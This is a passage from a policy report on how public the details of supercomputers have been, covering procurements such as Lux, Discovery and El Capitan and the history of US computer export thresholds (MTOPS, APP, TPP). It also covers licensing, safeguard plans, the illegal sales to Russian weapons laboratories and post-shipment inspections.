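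Outsiders therefore knew LUMI-AI's price, location and chips when the contract was signed, much as with El Capitan, and they learned the exact chip models sooner. But they had less warning, because the contract became public at most 16 months before the planned start, whereas El Capitan's contract came more than three years before its planned delivery.

### Machines that the vendor helps to pay for

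In the last week of October 2025, the Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, several of them through partnerships with chip and cloud companies. Zhang (2025), in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*, found that the announcements did not disclose how much the companies would contribute, and the laboratories' spokespeople would not add details. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. The Solstice announcement gave no expected date of operation.

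Two of the nine are at Oak Ridge, and they can be compared directly because the Department of Energy announced them on the same day but bought them in different ways. *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes Discovery as a traditional procurement. Lux was the first under a new model, in which AMD and the department both invest and share the computing power. The department expected this model to cut the time to set up a machine "from years to months".

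| | Discovery | Lux |
|---|---|---|
| How the department obtained it | Competitive purchase | Partnership with AMD |
| Published requirements | Draft in September 2023 | None apparent |
| Announcement | 27 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| Planned date at announcement | 2028 | Early 2026 |
| Separate price | Not announced | Not announced |

Discovery's public record, like El Capitan's, began with technical requirements published before the award. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Requirements Document for OLCF-6* (2023), written when the machine was known only by its project number, contains the mission need, guidance for bidders and the definitions of its requirements. It appeared two years before the award and about five before the planned delivery. Nothing similar seems to have been published for Lux before its announcement, so outsiders had no target to measure the finished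 machine against and no public competition to suggest that the price was reasonable.

The partnership also obscured the cost of the competitive purchase. AMD describes the $1 billion as combined private and public investment in both Lux and Discovery, so outsiders cannot work out either machine's price or the taxpayer's share. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) gives the chip models for both machines but no chip counts or speeds. The only performance promised for Discovery is "significantly greater" than Frontier's. El Capitan's award had included both a price and a speed.

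Lux missed its early 2026 date. StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* still described it as under construction, with the first funded projects due in October. It entered the TOP500 at No. 14 on 16 November 2026 (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*), less than 13 months after the announcement. A faster purchase gives the public less notice. Here, the time between the first document and the first benchmark shrank from more than six years to about one.

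Once Lux was running, Oak Ridge National Laboratory published details of its speed, size and allocation of computing time. The machine reached 220.79 petaflop/s on LINPACK and has a peak of 317 petaflop/s. At 78 teraflop/s per chip, that peak implies 4,064 AMD chips, or 508 nodes of eight, which agrees with the laboratory's "4,000+" and "500+". The laboratory offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, enough to run about 400 nodes continuously. Half are for the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science. The other half are for paying users, including AMD, which will use them for development and testing, and companies that AMD brings in.

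The public knows more about how Lux is divided up than about how Livermore divides up El Capitan. But that information is public because Lux's operator chose to advertise for customers, and the half of the machine for paying users is open to proprietary work, whose results the users can keep to themselves. An outsider can learn that about 200 nodes' worth of a government computer is for sale, but not who has bought it or what they are running.

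### Buying with private money

insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024) reported that El Capitan ranked first and Microsoft's Eagle fourth on the November 2024 list. El Capitan's entry added a measured speed to more than six years of public documents. Microsoft had no duty to produce such documents for Eagle. A company buying for itself can negotiate with suppliers in private, keep its performance targets confidential and change them without telling the public. Its acceptance tests concern only the company and its supplier, and GAO has no reason to audit how heavily the machine is used.

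The difference matters most for AI because companies now own the larger machines. Lux has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Eagle had in 2023 and a very small fraction of the estimate for Meta's Prometheus. For machines like Prometheus, outsiders rely on company filings and building permits. Nobody has to publish a target speed for such a cluster before the chips arrive, or report afterwards whether the cluster met it.

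## Export-control thresholds and how they aged

A company may need its government's permission to sell a large computer abroad, even to a private buyer. Officials can enforce such a rule only if a published threshold separates powerful computers from ordinary ones. The US government has changed its threshold, or the way of calculating it, more than a dozen times since the early 1990s, mostly because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

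During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used CoCom, a committee in Paris that operated from 1950 to 1994, to agree on lists of goods that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc or China. Washington and Tokyo had a separate arrangement for supercomputers, since American and Japanese companies made most of them, as Meuer's counts showed. By the early 1990s the two governments had set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The arrangement could work as long as neither country sold what the other refused to sell and nobody else made a comparable machine.

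### What MTOPS counted

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the Commerce Department began using MTOPS in 1991 to decide when an export needed a licence. Exporters could calculate the figure from the manufacturer's data without running a test. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the full method in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule in which it stopped using MTOPS for computers.

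The calculation starts with a *computing element*, usually one arithmetic unit inside a processor. The exporter takes the shortest execution times that the manufacturer certifies for its operations and converts them into a rate, in millions of operations per second. The exporter then multiplies the rate by a factor for word length, the rule's term for precision:

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. The last step combines the elements, fastest first:

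MTOPS = T₁ + C₂T₂ + C₃T₃ + … + CₙTₙ

T is each element's rating and C is the factor that discounts it. If the elements share memory, C is 0.75 for every element after the first. If they have separate memories joined by data channels, C is 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, 0.60 for 33 to 64, 0.45 for 65 to 256 and 0.30 after that. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second generally reduce C further. So 64 elements rated at 1,000 MTOPS each, with separate memories and fast links, come to 1,000 + 31 × 750 + 32 × 600 = 43,450 MTOPS, about two thirds of the simple sum.

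These discounts roughly allowed for the time processors lose communicating. But the formula left out memory access times and the speed of the connections inside a machine. GAO reported that this was one reason officials and manufacturers had come to regard the formula as invalid. In December 1997, a meeting of government, industry and academic experts found that the performance of delivered machines could differ from their MTOPS ratings by a factor of two.

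### How fast the limit rose

In January 1996 the executive branch sorted countries into four tiers, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes. Exports to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers. Exports to Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, were virtually forbidden. Most of the later debate was about Tier 3.

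| Date | Limit above which a sale needed a licence (MTOPS; Tier 3 from 1996) |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export-control limit rose from 1,500 MTOPS at the end of 1995 to 190,000 in January 2002, a 127-fold increase, so it doubled about every 10 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise over eight years, which gives the same doubling time. If the starting point is instead the civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS just after the 1996 change, the doubling time is 15 months.

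The speed of the TOP500's leading machine grew more slowly than the export limit over the eight years. Fujitsu's NWT reached 124.5 gigaflop/s in 1993, and ASCI White, still first in January 2002, reached 7.2 teraflop/s, a 58-fold increase with a doubling time of about 16 months. Including the Earth Simulator, which arrived a few months later, shortens the doubling time to between 12 and 13 months. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s for 64-bit work, so the limit rose from about 1/640 of the leading machine's speed in 1993 to about 1/38 in early 2002.

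The limit rose so quickly because officials were following ordinary business computers, which were gaining processors as well as speed. In an August 2000 report to Congress, the President predicted that eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available early the next year, and the administration set the limit just above that, at 28,000. Under the formula, eight processors sharing memory count as 6.25, so each processor would have been rated at about 4,200 MTOPS. The limit of 190,000 was based on servers with 32 processors, which count as 24.25, or about 7,800 MTOPS per processor. Between the two machines, faster processors multiplied the rating by about 1.9, and the larger number of processors multiplied it by 3.9.

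The number of processors had also been the basis for separate military and civilian limits. The Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, explained in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) that agencies had once thought four-processor systems much easier to obtain and assemble than eight-processor ones. They no longer saw a difference, so they merged the two limits. By then the administration had promised to review the figures every six months.

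Each increase in the threshold also reduced what the government learned. Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, after the January 1996 increase. The remaining requirements to report sales to the government and allow inspections only partly made up for this.

### The studies behind the limits

For the 1996 limits, the administration relied on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. A useful limit had to be above the speed of computers that anyone could already buy but no higher than the speed that important military programs needed, so the study had to describe both the world market and the uses of computers in American national security.

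According to GAO's summary, the study found that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others at 10,000 or more. The civilian limit of 7,000 therefore matched both the level about to become uncontrollable and the first large group of military uses. The study judged controllability by six factors: a machine's power, its size, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units companies had sold, whether they sold through dealers and how much an entry-level model cost. It assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after companies began selling it openly, because manufacturers lost track of old machines when customers replaced them.

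The auditors complained that the study offered no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable, did not estimate the cost of controlling them, and gave only vague boundaries. For example, it put the number of units at which tracking became difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The official documents that followed were no more precise. GAO later told Congress that it could not assess the July 1999 limits because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

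The studies did leave a public inventory of national security applications and the speeds of the computers that ran them. It appeared in a 1998 sequel by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, and GAO reprinted the whole list over eleven pages. The list included 172 military applications running on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. Foreign laboratories and American voters could look up roughly what the US military did with its computers. Without export controls, the two departments would have had little reason to pay for the research.

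The Stanford team warned that the speed of the machine on which a program ran is only a rough guide to the speed the program needs. The inventory also covered only American uses. The team had asked US security agencies which countries could use such computers for which purposes, but received few answers. In 1998 it wrote that the government did not appear to be "effectively gathering such intelligence in a systematic fashion". The public therefore learned a good deal about US military computing but very little about military computing in the countries the United States was worried about.

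The limited evidence about other countries suggested that the gap had already closed. A Department of Energy study of June 1998 concluded that personal computers were adequate for the simple weapons a new nuclear state could design. It also found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they now had data from their nuclear tests that May, and that China could benefit most. According to GAO, the department's nuclear weapons agency judged in 2001 that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers. A few months later, the President raised the limit for China to 190,000 MTOPS.

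Defense Department officials told the auditors that the figure of 190,000 had been determined by the market and by what the administration thought it could control. The department's own data showed that 98% of its military computing needs were at or below that figure.

### A limit on boxes

Officials, manufacturers and auditors all objected that the system limited each machine but not what a buyer could do with many. Anyone could buy ordinary computers below the threshold and join them with commercial network equipment and free software. GAO reported in 2000 that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that had just come into force. The report included a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre in India, a Tier 3 country. An Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design.

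The auditors concluded that the controls were ineffective. They cited an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security" even though it had a direct interest in keeping weapons computing from rivals. The laboratory estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers. The MTOPS formula did not help, because exporters had to count processors together only if special hardware connected them or they came as parts of one machine.

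Defenders of the controls replied that a cluster was a poor substitute for a supercomputer. Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best large parallel machines. Los Alamos officials said that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because it lacked the manufacturer's software and staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Some problems do not divide into pieces that separate computers can solve, and military users in battle may not be able to wait for the answer. Industry experts estimated that companies sold only about 300 specialised machines for such problems each year, few enough to track. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters were not comparable in capability to a stand-alone machine.

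The dispute peaked over raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The State Department argued that clustering had made it impossible to control high-performance computers. GAO thought the increase premature, partly because a higher limit would save China and Russia from having to build clusters. Two years earlier, it had called the controls ineffective because clusters got round them. GAO's two positions are compatible if clusters provide much of the capability but take more labour. The controls would then serve only the modest purpose of making a rival's computing slower and more awkward.

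The auditors had the stronger case about the market. The President's report had relied on manufacturers, who said that 32-processor servers would flood the market in early 2002. Of the ten companies the report named, only Unisys was making one in May 2002. Commerce had received 16 licence applications in 2001 for machines at or above the old limit of 85,000, six of which were approved for China. Japan had sold no such machines to China, Russia or India. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that had replaced CoCom and worked by consensus, still had a limit of 28,000.

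The critics of the controls turned out to be right about the technology. Tianhe-1A's Chinese builders reached first place in 2010 by linking American processors together themselves.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

BIS replaced MTOPS for computers in April 2006, after the Wassenaar members agreed to the change the previous December. BIS explained that the old formula treated cheap commodity systems and specialised vector machines too much alike. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, and ordinary processors by then performed many of these for video and graphics. This could overstate a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

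The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only 64-bit additions and multiplications:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed, the operations it can do per clock cycle times the cycles per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Multiplying R by W gives a result in *weighted teraflops* (WT). BIS based the weights on LINPACK results and an analysis of applications, to roughly account for vector machines' higher performance on real programs. The first limit was 0.75 WT, equal to a peak of 2.5 teraflop/s for non-vector processors or 0.83 teraflop/s for vector processors.

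A machine made of 64 servers, each with two dual-core processors of a type common in 2006, has 256 cores. Each core runs at 2.4 billion cycles per second and performs two 64-bit operations per cycle, or 4.8 gigaflop/s. The machine's peak is therefore 1.23 teraflop/s, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.37 WT. If special hardware connected the servers, the MTOPS method would rate the same machine at roughly 400,000, counting only its 64-bit operations.

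| Measure | Rating of the machine | Limit | Rating as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS, 2002 to 2006 | About 400,000 | 190,000 | 210% |
| APP, from April 2006 | 0.37 WT | 0.75 WT | 49% |
| APP, from March 2023 | 0.37 WT | 70 WT | 0.5% |

Under the new formula, machines like this one immediately stopped needing a licence. Vector processors with the same peak speed would have scored 1.1 WT and needed one.

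The 2006 rule also settled the argument about clusters by excluding them, so exporters were not to calculate an APP for processors joined by a local network. BIS justified the 0.75 WT threshold partly by what other countries could already build, citing "the Chinese commodity cluster systems currently ranked on the Top-500 List". A voluntary ranking thus served as evidence for a legal threshold, and Chinese owners who had submitted their clusters for prestige helped to loosen American controls on computers generally.

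In 2000, GAO recorded a proposal from some experts to go further and require a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the TOP500, or perhaps its top 250 or 100. The limit would then have risen automatically, based on a test that anyone could repeat. It has since become clearer that manufacturers' and owners' decisions about publicity would also have moved this US legal limit. Manufacturers raised the list's entry threshold by submitting copies of the same system, and Chinese owners lowered it when they stopped submitting.

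A government advisory committee also considered using LINPACK itself. It noted that results depend on the customer's operating system, which the exporter may not know. Industry representatives expected designers to build computers around any official test.

Complaints about how officials chose the number continued after the unit changed. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for 0.75 WT, like earlier ones, did not fully comply with a 1998 law. The law requires the President to tell Congress what computers between the old and new limits are available abroad, what military uses they have and how those uses would affect national security.

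The APP limit then rose more slowly than its predecessor. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 WT because the newest 32-processor business servers, which banks and hospitals were buying for their databases, were about to reach the old limit. BIS expected the increase to last a few years and to have no effect on the number of licence applications. The limit grew from 0.75 to 70 WT in 17 years, or about 31% a year, while the combined speed of the TOP500 grew about 70% a year until 2018 and 40% a year after that.

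A computer at the limit is now far slower than the leading supercomputers. One of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has a peak of 120.6 teraflop/s, or 36 WT if its processors count as ordinary ones, so two nodes would exceed the limit. The whole machine's APP would be more than 11,000 times the limit. The limit still separates large business servers from larger ones, but it no longer helps identify who has a supercomputer.

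### Speed within a volume

In October 2022 the US government extended its export controls beyond finished supercomputers to their chips and uses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed new restrictions on advanced chips, computers containing them, and goods meant for supercomputers in China. The rule needed a definition of a supercomputer that did not depend on who had assembled it. BIS defined one as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That is the volume of equipment 6.5 feet high covering 6,400 square feet of floor.

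The old objection about boxes doesn't apply to this definition, because a system built from thousands of small computers counts just as much as one sold whole. The volume distinguishes a single dense machine from the same number of chips scattered across a country's offices. Size also matters physically because signals take longer to travel between distant processors. An owner might avoid the definition by spreading the racks out, but would have to buy longer cables and would lose some speed.

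A threshold set at a fixed number of petaflop/s will become outdated as chips get faster, just as the earlier limits did. In the TOP500, Microsoft's Eagle has a 64-bit peak of about 59 teraflop/s per chip, and at that speed it takes 1,700 chips to make a supercomputer in this sense. Oak Ridge's Lux reaches 78 teraflop/s per chip, so 1,300 are enough.

The chip limits changed sooner, after a year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical criteria for restricted chips with simpler ones. It also named the computers and other equipment covered in nine further product categories, instead of leaving exporters to work out which items met the chip criteria. The following April, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in the 2023 rules.

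The main unit for chips is now *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit operations if the chip performs half as many per second. BIS had dropped short operations from its formula in 2006 because they exaggerated the power of ordinary processors, but by 2022 they were the operations AI developers wanted most.

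### Chip rules in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted many sales to a group of close allies and set quotas in TPP elsewhere. Under a simplified procedure, sellers could supply a single customer with up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The framework was also the first US rule to restrict exports of the trained parameters of some AI models trained with compute above a set threshold. BIS gave companies time to comment before the compliance date, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before that date arrived.

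In January 2026, BIS set conditions for selling certain chips to China (BIS 2026). The seller must show that the exports will not use up manufacturing capacity needed for American customers, and the buyer must have adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also verify the chip's performance. Under MTOPS, by contrast, exporters relied on execution times that the manufacturer certified.

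A second attempt to require worldwide permits for AI chips ended at the draft stage when the Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the discussions as preliminary, and the government gave no other details.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also requires licences for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered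 in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever the data center is.

When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said that remote computing in third countries should not become a way around limits on physical shipments. A similar problem arose in 2000, when buyers could assemble a cluster instead of importing a fast computer. Buyers can now rent computing without importing any hardware. Officials need to know whose work a data center is running to enforce a limit on rented computing.

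## What exporters had to report and how sites were inspected

A company that wanted to sell a computer above the export limit had to tell the US government the buyer's name and intended use, and wait for permission. In the late 1990s Congress also required advance notice for smaller machines and told officials to visit the computers after delivery. Export controls thus required reporting and inspections at a time when the TOP500 depended entirely on volunteers.

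### Licences and security plans

The seller applied to the Commerce Department for a licence, and the department consulted other agencies. Buyers in riskier countries also had to sign a *security safeguard plan*, a set of promises about how they would use and guard the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard version from the 2000s. The buyer promised not to use the computer to develop nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, and not to move or upgrade it without American permission. The buyer's security staff had to monitor the machine round the clock, approve every user, inspect programs when necessary and keep usage logs for at least two years. American officials could inspect the site at short notice and analyse the programs on the computer.

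Most commercial buyers only had to certify how they would use the machine, but some security plans were very strict. The Hong Kong Observatory kept its Cray behind a glass wall under 24-hour closed-circuit television. Tech Monitor reported that a senior forecaster there could see the machine but not touch it.

### The Cray sales to India

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the machine for military work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had reached a tentative agreement on safeguards after a year of deadlock. The terms were secret. The United States had apparently dropped its demands for American operators and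 surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty.

President Reagan accepted the terms in a March 1987 letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi (National Security Archive, 1987). The two governments signed that October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India had wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, at $20 million. An Indian minister told parliament's upper house that the processors were identical and that the smaller model met the country's needs (Rajya Sabha, 1987). NCMRWF, the weather center in New Delhi, dedicated the machine on 25 March 1989.

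*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram) reported that the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994. Cray employees were probably stationed there too, judging by a trade newsletter's account of a second sale, cited in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993). In that account, American negotiators proposed that Cray representatives "also" be placed at the buyer's site.

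Cray's best evidence that the safeguards worked was a complaint, reported in the Times of India in May 1992, that the weather center had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to do urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Someone was evidently controlling access, but the engineers had asked openly. Their case is little evidence of whether the center would have noticed a weapons calculation that a legitimate user passed off as weather research.

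Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), described the failure of the second sale, a $10 million X-MP that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Agencies in Washington argued for two years over how to prevent its use in weapons work. The Indian government balked at having Cray staff on site and gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then Indian engineers had spent about $10 million developing their own machine, the Param, from small processors that anyone could buy, and had sold it to 14 customers, including two research institutes in Russia.

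Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, said the Param vindicated the policy. He argued that just because someone could make a pistol, you did not have to sell him an assault rifle. A Cray official complained that the government had created a competitor. The US government also lost information, because a Param came with no American staff, usage logs or inspection rights.

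Even when a buyer accepted a safeguards plan, officials disagreed about its value. In 1994 the government approved a Cray for a network of Israeli universities, some of which it knew were doing nuclear and missile research. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reported that Cray staff would have access to the machine at all times but would not monitor it constantly and could not disable it. Cray expected the government to learn of any large, suspicious calculation. An American official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf", because skilled Israeli scientists could defeat the safeguards. The universities were also allowed to design aircraft on the machine, and even an expert could hardly tell airflow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile.

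### Leaving it to the seller

From January 1996, civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries such as China, Israel and Russia could buy computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The higher limit also removed the need for a security plan. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, one machine could now go to an Israeli site that American personnel could not enter.

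Sellers had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. GAO (1998) noted that sellers also had to record the shipment date, the end use, and the names and addresses of the end user and every intermediary. But they did not have to tell the government before shipping.

The weakness became clear within a year. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) gives the Justice Department's account. In February 1996 IBM applied for a licence to sell a computer to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. IBM also needed approval from Germany, from which the machine would be shipped, and Germany refused in May. That month IBM's Russian subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent, about a network of smaller computers joined by a fast switch. The subsidiary also arranged for laboratory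 staff to see such a network at a Japanese government site.

In September the subsidiary sold Ofort 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million, knowing that they were for Arzamas-16. A truck took them there from the Netherlands in early October. In mid-October, when the laboratory already had the computers, Commerce told IBM that it would not grant the original application for the time being. A 17th computer went to the laboratory in February 1997. According to court papers quoted in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil-field research.

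Another manufacturer, Silicon Graphics, sold four machines to Chelyabinsk-70, also a weapons laboratory, without applying for a licence. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the computers were for environmental research and had not known the site was nuclear. However, the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* pointed out that a 1995 Commerce guide for exporters had listed Chelyabinsk's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". Milhollin (1997) blamed Commerce as well in his congressional testimony, *Selling US Supercomputers*. He said that the government's nuclear experts had asked Commerce in early 1996 to send manufacturers a list of sensitive sites, and that it had refused because it did not want to name sites in friendly countries.

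Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced the purchases at a press conference on 13 January 1997 (Diamond, 1997, *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*). He said that Russia would use the machines to simulate nuclear explosions. Milhollin thought that Americans would probably never have heard of the sales without this boast.

IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts. It paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, about four times its revenue from the sales, and a civil penalty of $171,000. Commerce also barred it from exporting for two years but suspended the ban. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty much later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which took that name in April 2002, announced that the company would pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. The civil case also covered the company's failure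 to report sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

Russia refused to return the IBM machines. Under a 1999 agreement, it moved 16 of them out of the weapons laboratories to a civilian "open computing center", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

### Ten days' notice

Congress responded to the Russian sales, and to a similar sale in China, in the defence authorisation act of November 1997. The Federal Register (1998) published the resulting rule on 3 February. Anyone planning to export a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country now had to notify Commerce first. Commerce sent the notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the seller needed a licence. Otherwise the seller could ship without one, but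 had to report the export in writing within 30 days.

Officials also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country from 18 November 1997, whether or not it had needed a licence. GAO reviewed both duties in September 1999. The table covers notices from February 1998 to March 1999, and exports and visits in the law's first year, which ended in November 1998.

| Destination | Notices | Objections | Computers exported | Computers visited |
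|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 33 | 21 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 29 | 20 |
| Others | 207 | 8 | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 938 | 101 | 390 | 104 |

Sellers filed about 16 notices a week. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* had predicted about two, based on export figures that William Reinsch of the Commerce Department gave in April 1997.

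ACDA raised 59 objections and Defense 55, some of them to the same sales. Most of ACDA's objections concerned China, especially telecommunications companies that ACDA considered close to the military. More than half of the notices for India drew an objection, mainly because of the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests in May 1998. The State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds. Commerce did not think the rules allowed objections on those grounds.

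Commerce approved 16 of the 101 sales that drew an objection and denied six. It returned the other 79 applications "without action", because the seller asked it to or because documents were missing. GAO pointed out that this blocked the export just as a denial would. Some sellers then offered the same customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. Commerce had no system for tracking resubmitted applications, so it relied on its licensing officers to remember earlier applications or on sellers to mention them.

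### Visits

For a *post-shipment verification*, Commerce sent officers from Washington, usually in pairs, or staff from the local embassy. They recorded the computer's serial number and address, looked for upgrades, asked who had remote access, and considered whether its use matched the stated purpose. They also noted whether security seemed too strict for a commercial business, a possible sign of military involvement.

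Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed visits in the first year were favourable. The total left out one verification still open, in which officials had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. A favourable result meant only that an official had seen the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with its licence or exemption.

China accounted for 190 of the 286 computers that officials had not visited. It had refused all visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when Commerce and the Chinese trade ministry agreed on a legally non-binding arrangement. China would permit some visits, but not to the 105 computers that had arrived after the law took effect but before the arrangement. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that visits required. Commerce made sellers obtain certificates only for shipments after 11 February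 1999. Commerce considered it futile to request visits to the older machines, but GAO replied that the law still required them.

Elsewhere officials had visited 103 of 199 computers. Another 32 requests were waiting at embassies, and Commerce planned 55 visits for the following year.

The two agencies also disagreed about how much staff time the visits took. Commerce said that the visits took enforcement officers away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO found that Commerce could not name any other check it had dropped and had no analysis of when the visits would become impossible. In fiscal 1998, Commerce's teams made five trips, to Russia, Israel, Egypt and India. Trips usually lasted two to three weeks, so two-person teams would have spent about 20 to 30 person-weeks on them in total, excluding preparation and embassy time. This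 is a modest amount, although it would have grown with the number of machines. The teams also used these trips to check buyers before licensing and to explain the rules to local businesses.

### Who learned what

The reviewing agencies learned the buyer and purpose of each proposed sale, and Congress received an annual report on where the computers were and how their owners used them. The public got only a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999), which announced that exports had risen to 390 from 279 the previous calendar year, and that more than half of the computers officials visited belonged to the utilities, communications and finance sectors. Commerce withheld the full report because it contained "sensitive business information of U.S. companies". A list of buyers would have shown each manufacturer where its competitors were selling.

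GAO's audit reported figures by country and the agencies' reasons for objecting, but it did not name buyers. Outsiders learned buyers' names when a buyer boasted, a prosecutor brought charges or a seller advertised. Silicon Graphics, for example, publicised its sale of a computer to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Milhollin, who said the academy oversaw missile research, wanted the company to publish all its Tier 3 sales.

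Even the totals could mislead. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a House select committee's report on China, estimated that the country might have received 603 American machines since 1996, including 434 that companies "were to" export in the first nine months of 1998. But the Commerce Department counted only 191 actual exports to China in a full year that included those months. The committee had probably counted notices, many of which did not lead to a sale.

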